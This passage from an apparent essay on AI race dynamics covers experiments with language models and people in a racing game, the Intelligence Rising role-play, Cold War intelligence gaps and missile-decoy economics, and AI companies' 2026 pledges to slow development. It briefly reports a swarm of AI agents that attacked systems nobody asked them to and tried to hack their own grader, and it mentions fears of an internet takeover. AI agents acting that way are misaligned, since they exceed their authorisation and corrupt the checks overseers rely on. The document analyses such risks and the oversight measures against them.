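The best predictor of a player's next choice also varied. It was the rival's last move for people and for Claude Sonnet 5, the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk for two of the Gemini models.

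A sentence of instructions could outweigh all of these. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive to some models at one of six levels, from cautious to bold. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, so an experimenter could get nearly any level of recklessness from some models by changing the description. People's measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to how they raced.

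It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers checked this in detail only with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model not among the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those that asked it to update the state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. Telling the same game as a different story changed its rate of Unsafe play by up to 34 percentage points. Newer models may do much better, so these errors don't show that the seven misunderstood the race.

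#### More than two companies

In races with three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of companies. The results are a poor test of the theory that races with more companies are more dangerous, because the payoffs in each round and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of companies, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk.

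GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). When its instructions described a bold executive, the order reversed, and it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. This is probably because companies that often choose Unsafe tend to take the lead, so reckless players are more common among the leaders. The human data on falling behind have the same problem, because nobody assigned players their positions during the race.

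### Role-playing governments and companies

All the races above allow only a few moves. Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, lets players negotiate, spy, sign treaties and go to war. Two teams usually play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each two-year turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to use its research capacity. It can keep its choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens next, sometimes by rolling dice.

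Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, reviewed 43 sessions held between September 2020 and July 2024. They did not count how many ended in conflict or cooperation, but they described how often certain things happened:

| Event | How often |
|---|---|
| Companies raced each other when research was public | Almost always |
| The side that was behind attacked to stop the leader | In quite a few sessions |
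| China seized Taiwan's chip factories | In about a third of the most recent sessions |
| Players used nuclear weapons | In a few sessions |
| Players agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly | In a few sessions |
| Someone broke such an agreement | Usually |
| A team delayed deploying the most advanced AI over imminent safety concerns | Never |

The last row is surprising because the facilitator offered the deploying team this choice in almost every session, and many players knew the dangers well. In at least ten sessions, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance.

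Often several teams reached the most advanced AI in the final turn, so there was no single winner. Each team rolled separately to see whether its system was safe, and one unsafe system meant a bad ending for everyone. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe, two would both be safe only 64% of the time, so a second team added to the shared risk.

#### What produced cooperation

Cooperation usually came from governments, which took over their companies or formed partnerships with them. Prospects were best when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and signed agreements with strict verification. Some players paused development before reaching the most advanced AI. These pauses often prevented a catastrophe, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues think they may be less realistic.

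It also helped if each side promised to let the other keep its form of government, whoever finished first. Without such a promise, the side that was behind tended to see the leader's success as a threat to its existence and to attack, even when the leader had been careful about safety. In the models, a state that dreads losing has less reason to slow down. Making defeat less terrible also removed a reason for war in the role-play. But players struggled to find a way to hold the winner to this promise, as they did with offers to share the prize.

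Domestic politics could undo an agreement. When an American election moved the presidency from a Democrat to a Republican, the new president often abandoned the earlier strategy, and other states stopped trusting American commitments. The models leave this out because they treat each country as one player with fixed aims.

#### How much the game built in

The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so the racing is partly a product of the rules and these frequencies are not forecasts. After a treaty, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it wanted to defect, which may have suggested the idea. The same three people helped design the game, ran the sessions, judged the players' moves and wrote the review. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions and otherwise relied mostly on memory. Most players came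 from Europe and North America, including those who played Chinese leaders.

The sessions are more useful for finding moves that simpler models omit. Theft of AI systems or research secrets was among the most common events, and it could quickly eliminate a lead. A state that expects its rival to steal whatever it builds has less to gain from racing, but also less reason to trust a rival that claims to have stopped.

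### From players to firms and states

Small stakes limit the AI-race experiment, and a larger bonus would not fully solve the problem. A setback cost the winner a few pounds they had just won, so nobody could end up worse off than before the race, which corresponds to D = 0 in the basic game. Many of the models' more hopeful results depend on a disaster that harms competitors by much more than the prize is worth, and no experimenter could ethically impose one.

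Online players also decide alone, within two minutes, and answer to nobody. Firms and governments have analysts and time to calculate, which might bring them closer to the theory, though pressure from shareholders, voters and internal rivals might have the opposite effect. Practice brought Kassab and Xie's players closer to the predictions, but each person in the AI race played only once. That may be realistic in one respect, because competitors racing for a single decisive technology would get no practice either.

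Players in the AI race could not talk, make binding promises or pay each other, so their failure to settle on Safe does not show that an agreement would fail. Promises raised cooperation sharply in the experiment by Charness and colleagues, who enforced them. In Intelligence Rising, players had to find their own means of enforcement, and they usually failed. The contrast suggests that enforcement matters more than the chance to talk, but the two settings differ in too many other ways to prove it.

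General tendencies are more likely than exact rates to carry over to firms and states. The 56% rate of Unsafe play depends on the points the experimenters chose, whereas people copy their rivals in many different games. The races studied by Kassab and Xie and by Breitmoser and colleagues had different rules, but in both, close rivals put in the most effort, as theory predicts.

The models are least accurate in predicting how strongly people respond to changes in the payoffs. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% should have greatly changed behavior in the AI race, but it made no visible difference. Breitmoser and colleagues found a similar lack of sensitivity in races without any danger. If executives and officials respond as weakly, a higher estimate of the risk from AI would slow them down less than the models imply, and seeing a rival slow down might influence them more.

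## Spies, decoys and countermeasures in the 1950s

Executives and officials who mainly react to a rival must first find out what it is doing. In the 1950s, American officials knew so little about Soviet weapons that they twice prepared for forces that did not exist. A technology race with no reward for restraint might resemble the Cold War spying contest. In this analogy, each side spent too much on deceiving the other and detecting its deceptions, because stopping alone would only have made it easier to fool.

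The record fits only part of the analogy. False beliefs about Soviet forces did push American spending up, but spying also corrected them, and most of the money for missile decoys came later. Foreign Affairs' *Spy vs. AI* also draws on the early 1950s, but it uses the U-2 spy plane as a model for an American effort to be first in using AI for intelligence.

### The bomber gap

The Soviet Union's new heavy jet bomber, the Bison, first appeared in public in 1954, when one took part in Moscow's May Day parade. American observers saw as many as ten at a time rehearsing for the following year's parade. Until then, analysts had expected series production to start in the third quarter of 1955, with only 50 of the bombers in service by mid-1957. The National Security Archive's *NSC Briefing* (1955), dated four days before the 1955 parade, concludes from the sightings that the Soviet programme was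 well ahead of those estimates.

At Moscow's Aviation Day that July, a small group of bombers looked like a large one because, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, the aircraft flew out of sight, turned round and passed over the crowd again. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* notes that people later blamed this trick for the "bomber gap", the belief that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in heavy bombers. The Eisenhower administration sped up production of the B-52 bomber. The US Air Force claimed that the Soviets had almost 100 Bisons, but U-2 photographs of nine long-range bomber bases in July 1956 showed none.

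Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012) calls such displays "deterrence on the cheap". The second flyby cost the Soviet Union little more than fuel, but the United States responded by building a larger fleet of real bombers.

### The missile gap

In August 1957, the Soviet Union announced the first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched the satellite Sputnik. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said in February 1959 that the country had organised mass production of ICBMs. CIA analysts had no well-placed source in the missile programme, and that June they accepted his claim as fact. But the first Soviet ICBM was so cumbersome that the Soviet Union deployed it at only one operational location while developing smaller missiles.

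Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of histories and documents, reproduce a comparison of the forecast that American intelligence agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have:

| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
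| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

There were reasons for doubt at the time. A panel of outside experts had expected the Soviets to carry out 30 to 40 test flights by July 1959, but by late August they had made only 25. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile analysis branch, estimated that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of construction on that scale. In early 1960, a working group examined about 95 suspected launch locations and could confirm only the test range.

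None of this settled the question, because American planes had not photographed large parts of the country, and Air Force officers could always argue that the missiles were there. To disprove the gap, analysts had to show that missiles were absent almost everywhere, which is much harder than finding one.

The military services' interests also influenced their estimates. Later in 1960, the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile threat, predicted about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, predicted about 50. Even the lower figure was more than ten times too high, so rivalry between the services cannot explain the whole error.

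The shock of 1957 led the United States to start or accelerate about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. By 1961 the missile gap favoured the United States, which had about 40 operational ICBMs to the Soviet Union's four. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cites a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND Corporation analyst, for these figures.

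### Spies and those who put up with them

Soviet secrecy made the mistake possible. The police watched foreign visitors, kept them out of most of the country and punished citizens who talked to them. In 1953, Soviet fighters damaged and nearly shot down a British plane sent to photograph a missile test centre. The U-2 flew higher and photographed the main test sites, but it never covered most of the places where the Soviets might have deployed ICBMs.

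In August 1960, after more than a dozen failed attempts, the first fully successful American spy satellite brought back more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In spring 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing and had very few working ICBMs.

The agencies had estimated that there would be 50 to 100 Soviet launchers in mid-1961, according to a document published by the U.S. Department of State. That September, they cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), from the department's records. They also forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, when the actual number was 91. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented and predicted 250.

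The United States showed some restraint even in this contest. Eisenhower stopped U-2 flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests and partly because he hoped for an arms agreement. *Spies in a Barrel* (bin Oslan and Johnson, 2024) presents a game that helps explain such choices. Each of two states has an intelligence officer, who decides how hard to spy, and a leader, who may discover the other side's spying. The harder an officer spies, the more likely the other side is to notice. A leader who discovers foreign spies can either ignore them or expose them, which ends good relations and both sides' spying.

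Suppose good relations are worth 10 a year to a state and its own spies bring in another 2. The state does better to tolerate foreign spies if they do it 5 worth of harm a year, but not if they do 15. If both officers know this limit and value the future enough, they stay within it. In bin Oslan and Johnson's model, such toleration is more likely the more the two states gain from their relationship, so it should be more common between allies than between enemies. Toleration could also fail if an intelligence service ignored its leader's wishes. The model contains no estimate of how often any of this happened, but it shows that a spying contest can reward restraint, contrary to the analogy's assumption.

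### Most decoy spending came later

A missile decoy is a cheap imitation of a warhead, meant to make defenders waste interceptors. *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, a history from the Washington research institute CSIS, dates the first American studies of how to get past missile defences to the early 1950s. By 1957, several advisory bodies had identified decoys and radar jamming as promising, and in 1958 the Air Force began its first formal work on them.

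The large programmes came in the 1960s. The Air Force sped up its work in 1961, as new intelligence about Soviet missile defences arrived, but a year later the general who had built up its ICBM programme still complained about a lack of urgency. A programme spanning the whole Defense Department began in 1963 and had spent more than $1.9 billion by 1978, or $9.4 billion in 2024 prices. That total also covers new kinds of warhead, so the decoys cost less.

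The United States deployed countermeasures slowly. By 1967, the Titan II was the only American missile force with dedicated ones. The Air Force bought just 150 of the first such systems for its more numerous Minuteman missiles, and in 1969 it postponed the next version until further signs of Soviet activity appeared.

Soviet engineers started three countermeasure projects of their own in 1958 and tested them in 1961 against an experimental Soviet missile defence. According to the defence's chief designer, none of the three defeated it: its operators could tell the decoys from the warhead, the second device never opened, and new radar tactics overcame the jammer. He had an obvious interest in saying so. A state commission later praised the three projects.

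Decoys in the 1950s were mostly the subject of studies and small tests, so they provide little evidence about overspending in that decade. They are still the clearest example of how one side's cheap purchase can make the other side's task expensive.

### How one side's decoys raise the other's costs

Ten warheads face ten interceptors, which cost 10 each and never miss, so no warhead gets through. The attacker then adds ninety decoys at 1 each, and the defender cannot tell them from warheads. Ten interceptors now face 100 objects, so each warhead has a 10% chance of being intercepted, and nine warheads get through on average. To stop every warhead, the defender needs ninety more interceptors, at a cost of 900.

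The cost-exchange ratio is what one side must spend to cancel one unit of the other side's spending. Here it is 900/90, or 10. It would be lower if the defender could accept some losses. With fifty interceptors, forty more than at the start, about half of the ten warheads would get through. The additional interceptors would cost 400, so the ratio would be 400/90, or about 4.4.

The defender can also buy a radar that identifies decoys. If it identified all of them, the original ten interceptors would be enough, so the radar would be worth up to 900. If it identified two thirds, thirty decoys would remain and the radar would be worth up to 600. The attacker might then need more convincing decoys. If these cost 5 each instead of 1, ninety would cost 450 and the cost-exchange ratio would fall from 10 to 2.

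An attacker could also buy more warheads instead of decoys. Against ten interceptors, nine extra warheads would get as many warheads through as ninety decoys would, so decoys are the better purchase only if a warhead costs more than ten times as much as a decoy. American engineers faced this choice in the mid-1960s. Decoys were bulky, and a missile that carried several warheads could aim each at a different target. CSIS quotes a description of adding another warhead as "almost like putting a weapon inside of a decoy", similar in cost but more certain to get through. Air Force opinion shifted towards multiple warheads. Britain's decoy programme, Chevaline, also proved slow and expensive, so the example's price of 1 per decoy may understate the attacker's costs.

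#### Defences that the attacker can see

A defender can choose where to put its interceptors as well as how many to buy. In the late 1950s, Robert Prim and Thornton Read of Bell Laboratories studied how to place interceptors when the attacker knows their locations. Under Prim-Read theory, the defender spreads them so that no target yields more damage per warhead than the defended targets do.

Suppose three cities are worth 60, 30 and 10, and each interceptor always stops one warhead, so destroying a city with k interceptors takes k + 1 warheads. If the defender places five interceptors at the first city, two at the second and none at the third, the attacker destroys a value of 10 per warhead whichever city it chooses. Moving two interceptors from the first city to the third would let four warheads destroy the first, a value of 15 per warhead. To reduce the damage per warhead from 10 to 5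 at every city, the defender needs seventeen interceptors instead of seven.

Decoys weaken this arrangement because they use up interceptors. If the defender fired at everything, an attacker who sent five convincing decoys followed by a single warhead would destroy the largest city.

#### Defences that the attacker cannot see

Strauch (1967), in *"Shell Game" Aspects of Mobile Terminal ABM Systems*, a RAND study for the Pentagon, asks how much a defender gains by hiding which targets its interceptors protect. The name comes from the street game in which a player guesses which shell covers the pea. In one example, 3,000 warheads attack 1,000 equally valuable targets. By Strauch's formulas, the defender saves:

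| Interceptors | Targets saved if the attacker knows where they are | Targets saved if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 200 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 400 |
| 3,000 | 250 | 571 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 727 |

Spreading 2,000 interceptors evenly over 1,000 targets gives each target two, and an attacker who knows this can destroy them all by sending three warheads to each. If the attacker doesn't know how the interceptors are allocated, the defender does better to leave a third of the targets undefended and give each of the others a random number of interceptors from one to five. The attacker's best reply is to send every target a random number of warheads, also from one to five. This wastes many warheads on undefended targets and sends too few to well-defended ones, so 60% of the defended targets survive.

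The exchange ratio depends heavily on how much the defender wants to save. A defender content to save 100 of the 1,000 targets needs 200 interceptors for every additional 1,000 warheads, while one that wants to save 900 needs 5,000. A state that wants only some of its missiles to survive for retaliation is therefore in a much better position than one trying to protect all its cities.

False targets help too. Suppose a defender has 1,000 missiles and wants an average of 500 to survive an attack by m warheads. With t launch sites, real and false, it needs about 500 × (2m/t − 1) interceptors. If a false site costs as much as an interceptor, the defender spends least when it has √(1,000m) sites in total. Against 4,000 warheads, it would buy 1,000 false sites and 1,500 interceptors, or 2,500 items in all, compared with 3,500 if it bought only interceptors. Against 16,000 warheads, the totals are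 6,500 and 15,500. When the attacker spends four times as much on warheads, a defender using false sites therefore spends only 2.6 times as much.

Deception therefore saves the defender money here, whereas in the first example it helped the attacker. Strauch assumes that all the weapons work perfectly and leaves out the costs of radars and of moving the interceptors. Either cost could reverse the advantage.

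#### Research on countermeasures

The two sides also compete to invent countermeasures. Golany, Kress and colleagues (2011), in *Resource Allocation in an Asymmetric Technology Race with Temporary Advantages*, model a defender trying to neutralise an enemy weapon already in use. The weapon does damage d per year until a countermeasure is ready. If the defender spends x, its chance of success per year is ax + b, where b stands for help that would arrive anyway, such as an ally's invention. Its expected total cost is

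x + d/(ax + b),

and the cheapest choice of x is √(d/a) − b/a, or zero if that is negative.

With d at 100, a at 0.01 and no outside help, the defender spends 100 and waits a year on average for a countermeasure. If the weapon does four times as much damage, the defender only doubles its spending. If outside help alone would bring a countermeasure in two years on average, the defender halves its spending to 50.

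The same approach applies to weapons that do not exist yet. The defender should spend about 88 now if the enemy needs a year on average to finish the weapon, and about 54 if it needs ten years. So starting on missile decoys in 1958, before the Soviet Union had a working missile defence, could have been sensible without anyone exaggerating the threat.

Golany and colleagues contrast winner-take-all races with their own model, in which the side that finishes first gains an advantage only until the other side catches up. They show that the contest has an equilibrium when both sides choose their budgets simultaneously, but they doubt that real opponents know enough about each other to reach it.

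### Spending that cancels out and spending by mistake

Money can go to waste even when both sides judge each other correctly. Suppose that, in the example with ninety decoys, getting nine warheads through is worth 180 to the attacker and costs the defender 1,800. Both must place their orders years ahead, without seeing the other's. The defender would buy the extra interceptors if the attacker were certain to buy decoys. But if the defender were certain to buy those interceptors, the attacker would save the 90 it would have spent on decoys, and the defender would then not need the extra interceptors.

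In equilibrium, each therefore buys half the time. In a quarter of cases both buy, spending a total of 990 without changing the situation. In another quarter, the defender spends 900 against decoys that do not exist. On average the attacker gains nothing and the defender loses 900, although neither has misjudged the odds. Unlike the over-investment in Tullock's lottery, this waste depends on secrecy, because if the defender could see the attacker's orders in time to match them, the attacker would have no reason to buy decoys.

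A treaty may not remove the waste either. CSIS notes that American spending on countermeasures rose after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences. Each side still had to consider what the other might build if the agreement failed. In 1978 the Pentagon's research chief told Congress that Soviet work on missile defence had intensified.

The bomber and missile gaps were mistakes of fact. If American officials had known that the Soviet Union had four launchers, they would have had no reason to prepare for 200. It is hard to say how much money the mistake wasted, because the United States was already developing ICBMs before Sputnik and would have deployed some anyway, and the missiles became useful when the Soviet force grew. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also says that not every mistaken sprint is dangerous or leaves a country with the wrong weapons, but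 it argues that better intelligence could have delayed the arrival of ICBMs.

#### Forecasts that were too low

In *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)*, Wohlstetter found that two Defense Secretaries usually underestimated future Soviet missile and bomber forces in the forecasts they gave Congress after the missile gap. He checked 51 forecasts, and the Soviet Union ended up with more than the middle of the forecast range in 49 cases and more than the top in 42. On average, the increase was at least double what the Secretaries had predicted. These results don't fit the common description of the missile gap as typical, with planners always assuming the worst and then buying too much.

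The 51 forecasts are not independent tests, since the Secretaries repeated similar assumptions year after year, but other records support the general finding. The U.S. Department of State's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) reported no evidence that the Soviets were trying even to match American numbers. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* concedes that forecasters in the 1960s did not recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American missile force.

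The missile gap shows how overestimating a rival can waste money, but underestimating one can waste it too. In the 1950s, the United States built huge air defences against bombers. Wohlstetter says that the early studies behind them were based on the assumptions that ICBMs would not matter until the late 1960s and that hydrogen bombs would have little military importance. Planners with a higher opinion of Soviet technology might have spent less on stopping bombers.

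#### Whether each side was reacting to the other

The spy-race analogy also assumes that each side spent because the other did. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) dispute this in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*. They quote Harold Brown, a Defense Secretary in the 1970s, on Soviet spending: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." They also cite a 1995 study for the Pentagon, which found that the number of Soviet weapons grew because the Soviet arms industry needed steady production. The study also found that Soviet planners did respond to American advances in weapon quality.

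Trachtenberg and colleagues wrote for a policy institute that was defending new American nuclear weapons, and many of the officials they interviewed had helped make the policies in question. But Trachtenberg and colleagues do not deny that the two sides influenced each other, and an official history they cite describes that influence as too complicated for any single rule to explain. Wohlstetter gives an example in which one side foresaw a build-up and chose not to respond. Robert McNamara, Defense Secretary for most of the 1960s, decided against a large missile defence for American cities because the Soviet Union could add missiles to overcome it.

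Countermeasures fit the action-reaction account better than total budgets do, which is unsurprising, since each is designed to cancel a particular weapon. The Air Force sped up work on decoys when Soviet defences seemed to advance and postponed purchases when it was unsure about those defences. But this does not show that American restraint would have produced Soviet restraint in general.

#### When it pays to make a rival spend

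A purchase may achieve its purpose even if the other side counters it. In *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs*, Schelling (1967) discusses a five-cent bullet and a hundred-dollar bulletproof vest. An opponent who values their life will buy the vest, so the person who bought the bullet hurts no one but makes the opponent spend 2,000 times as much.

Schelling shows that when an attacker spends 90 on decoys and makes the defender spend 900, the attacker's gain depends on what the defender gives up, not only on the sums spent. If the 900 would otherwise have bought weapons to use against the attacker, the attacker is safer. If the defender's government takes the money from its civilians, the attacker gets no military benefit, and may lose if it would rather those civilians were better off. Equal sums may also matter more to one side than the other.

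What the rival buys also matters. Schelling imagines an enemy with a fixed budget who can either concentrate many missiles at a few sites or spread fewer missiles over more sites. The concentrated force is better for a surprise attack, while the dispersed force is better at surviving one. Pushing the enemy towards dispersal could make both sides safer. The Soviet bomber display did the opposite, because it made the United States spend money on bombers that could attack the Soviet Union.

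The case for imposing costs on a rival is weaker still in a winner-take-all race with a shared danger. A competitor might want its rival to spend more on security, since that leaves less for speed, but frightening the rival into going faster would raise the risk of disaster for both.

#### The value of finding out

Reconnaissance is the part of the record that least fits the analogy. The U-2, the satellites and Penkovsky were all ways of seeing through deception, and together they ended both false alarms. Bird and Bird say the 1961 estimate gave American planners their first sound basis in over seven years for deciding what weapons to buy. According to the Cold War Museum, reconnaissance had already relieved some of the pressure on Eisenhower and let him explore ways to slow weapons development.

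The United States continued its build-up despite better intelligence, deploying 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. The Air Force kept disputing the estimates even after satellite evidence had begun to contradict its position. Still, the government would probably have spent more on missiles if it had put less money into intelligence.

### What carries over to a technology race

Bluffing about progress may be easier in AI than it was with missiles. Satellites exposed Khrushchev's bluff because an ICBM needed a large launch site, whereas software leaves less to photograph. The AI researcher Missy Cummings, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns that a country could fake an advance and cause others to spend heavily trying to copy something that may be impossible. A company that exaggerates its progress to impress investors might unintentionally alarm its rivals in the same way.

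Theft is a risk in an AI race too, and it can shrink a lead that took years to build. Soviet spies obtained the American design for a plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists copied it for their first nuclear test in 1949, so secrets produced by the American sprint helped the Soviet Union catch up. In the role-playing sessions that Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed, players often learned of a theft only near the end, when they had little chance of recovering. The reviewers consider such a discovery one of the most likely triggers for a war late in an AI race.

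Theft changes the incentive to race in the two-developer game. At D = 0, a lone racer has an expected payoff of 67.5 and its slow rival 7.5. If the rival steals the racer's lead, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 37.5, so the theft transfers 30 from the racer to the rival. Suppose the racer spends on security and the rival on spying, and their chances of success are proportional to what they spend, as in Tullock's lottery. For a prize of 30, each spends 7.5, and the theft succeeds half the time. The racer's expected payoff is then 67.5 − 15 − 7.5 = 45.

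That is less than the 47.5 it would get if both went slow, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt. The 15 that the two spend on spying and security brings them no joint benefit, but the prospect of it makes racing alone unattractive. This assumes that a stolen system is no more dangerous than the original. If the thief is less careful, theft may both reduce the incentive to race and raise the risk of disaster. Strong security makes a lead more valuable, which increases the incentive to race.

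Unlike a winner-take-all race, the spying contest had no finish line or single prize. A new radar or decoy gave one side an advantage only until the other found an answer, and a side with fewer missiles could still deter an attack if enough of them would survive it. Neither Soviet bluffing nor American overestimates decided the Cold War, and both governments had time to correct their mistakes. The record is therefore useful evidence about secrecy and misjudgement, but not about how competitors behave when second place is worth nothing.

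For better intelligence to calm a technology race, timing matters most. The United States needed four years after the first Soviet ICBM test to disprove the missile gap. In the earlier example of a pact between two developers, a developer racing in secret needed only 12 months to make its lead decisive.

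## What AI companies and governments have done when asked to slow down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. No leading lab announced a pause in response. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks a pause made little sense then, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In Gan's terms, a month of delay was worth little in 2023 because it would have added little safety knowledge. By September 2026, Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down.

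### The call to pace the frontier

His essay appeared on 12 September. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, had left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) also mentions a petition to the US government from more than 1,000 AI workers.

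Amodei had two main reasons. The first was that since about the summer, AI systems had been doing more of the work of building their successors, and progress had sped up. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

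Dario Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, with employee-level access, so that others can check whether it keeps its commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did. Companies in democracies would also agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The agreement among companies could conflict with competition law, so Amodei wants a US antitrust waiver for it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

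Amodei also accepts that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead. He hopes to gain a year or two for safety research, but the best Chinese models are only some months behind. Without Chinese restraint, then, the plan seems to require a longer lead than American companies have. His support for export controls, which could lengthen that lead, partly addresses this problem.

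#### What the endorsements are worth

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the heads of rival labs responded the same day. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay came out. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed early that afternoon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct in the evening. Altman also promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. He said the shift towards safety would have a cost, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The Hebrew article *After the Crazy Weekend* (Edelson, 2026) reports that Altman proposed that companies make a "safety case", a written argument that a system is safe, before training a stronger model.

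These endorsements are weak evidence of which game the companies are playing. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, every developer prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, and so has reason to praise a common rule. Telling the two games apart would require seeing what a company does when it expects its rivals to go slow.

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was just a bid to capture the regulators or an election-season ploy. *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026) recounts that the White House science adviser made a similar point, telling the labs they were free to stop if they thought their products were dangerous. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma can keep racing and still sincerely want a rule that slows everyone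 down, just as hockey players who play without helmets may vote to require them.

A more awkward objection is that Anthropic was ahead. Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the leading company set the pace in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* A rule that slows everyone equally preserves the current order, so a leader can gain from it even if it cares nothing about safety. That motive is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's endorsement, since Karpf describes OpenAI as losing to Anthropic, but OpenAI had not yet given up anything by agreeing.

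### Six weeks and fourteen days

At the end of November, Anthropic partly met Sacks's challenge. It postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help build stronger ones. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes.

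Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As a rough estimate from Gan's formulas, if one of three evenly matched labs finished the takeoff period six weeks late, its chance of winning would fall from 33% to 31%, and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 74%. The lab's own expected payoff would hardly change, because racing labs in the model already choose the speed that maximizes it.

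A company could therefore make a delay this short purely out of self-interest, so we can't infer from it whether a company would slow down if doing so would seriously hurt it. Investors don't seem to have been alarmed, but one morning's trading is weak evidence. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% on the morning of the announcement, though they had dipped below their offering price the week before.

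Anthropic's 14-day wait drew harsher criticism from Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had understood Amodei to be offering to slow to 50 km/h. He now thinks the offer is closer to 85. He supposes that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, while six of 60 to 90 days add up to between 12 and 18 months. Only the longer wait could deliver roughly the lower end of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. These totals are upper limits, because the company can keep working with its older models during each wait.

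#### A reward for caution

In the basic game, a developer gets no credit for the safety it provides. Amodei disputes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a cautious developer attracts better staff, which gives rivals a reason to copy it.

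This account comes from an interested party, but it's plausible for practices that require little sacrifice. OpenAI matched the promise on evaluators within hours. Copying a delay in training requires a much larger sacrifice, and in December it was too early to know whether any rival would do it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also objects that Anthropic's strategy gives it a reason to race, because it has more influence if it leads, and that its speed induces others to race. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

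### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems
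- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

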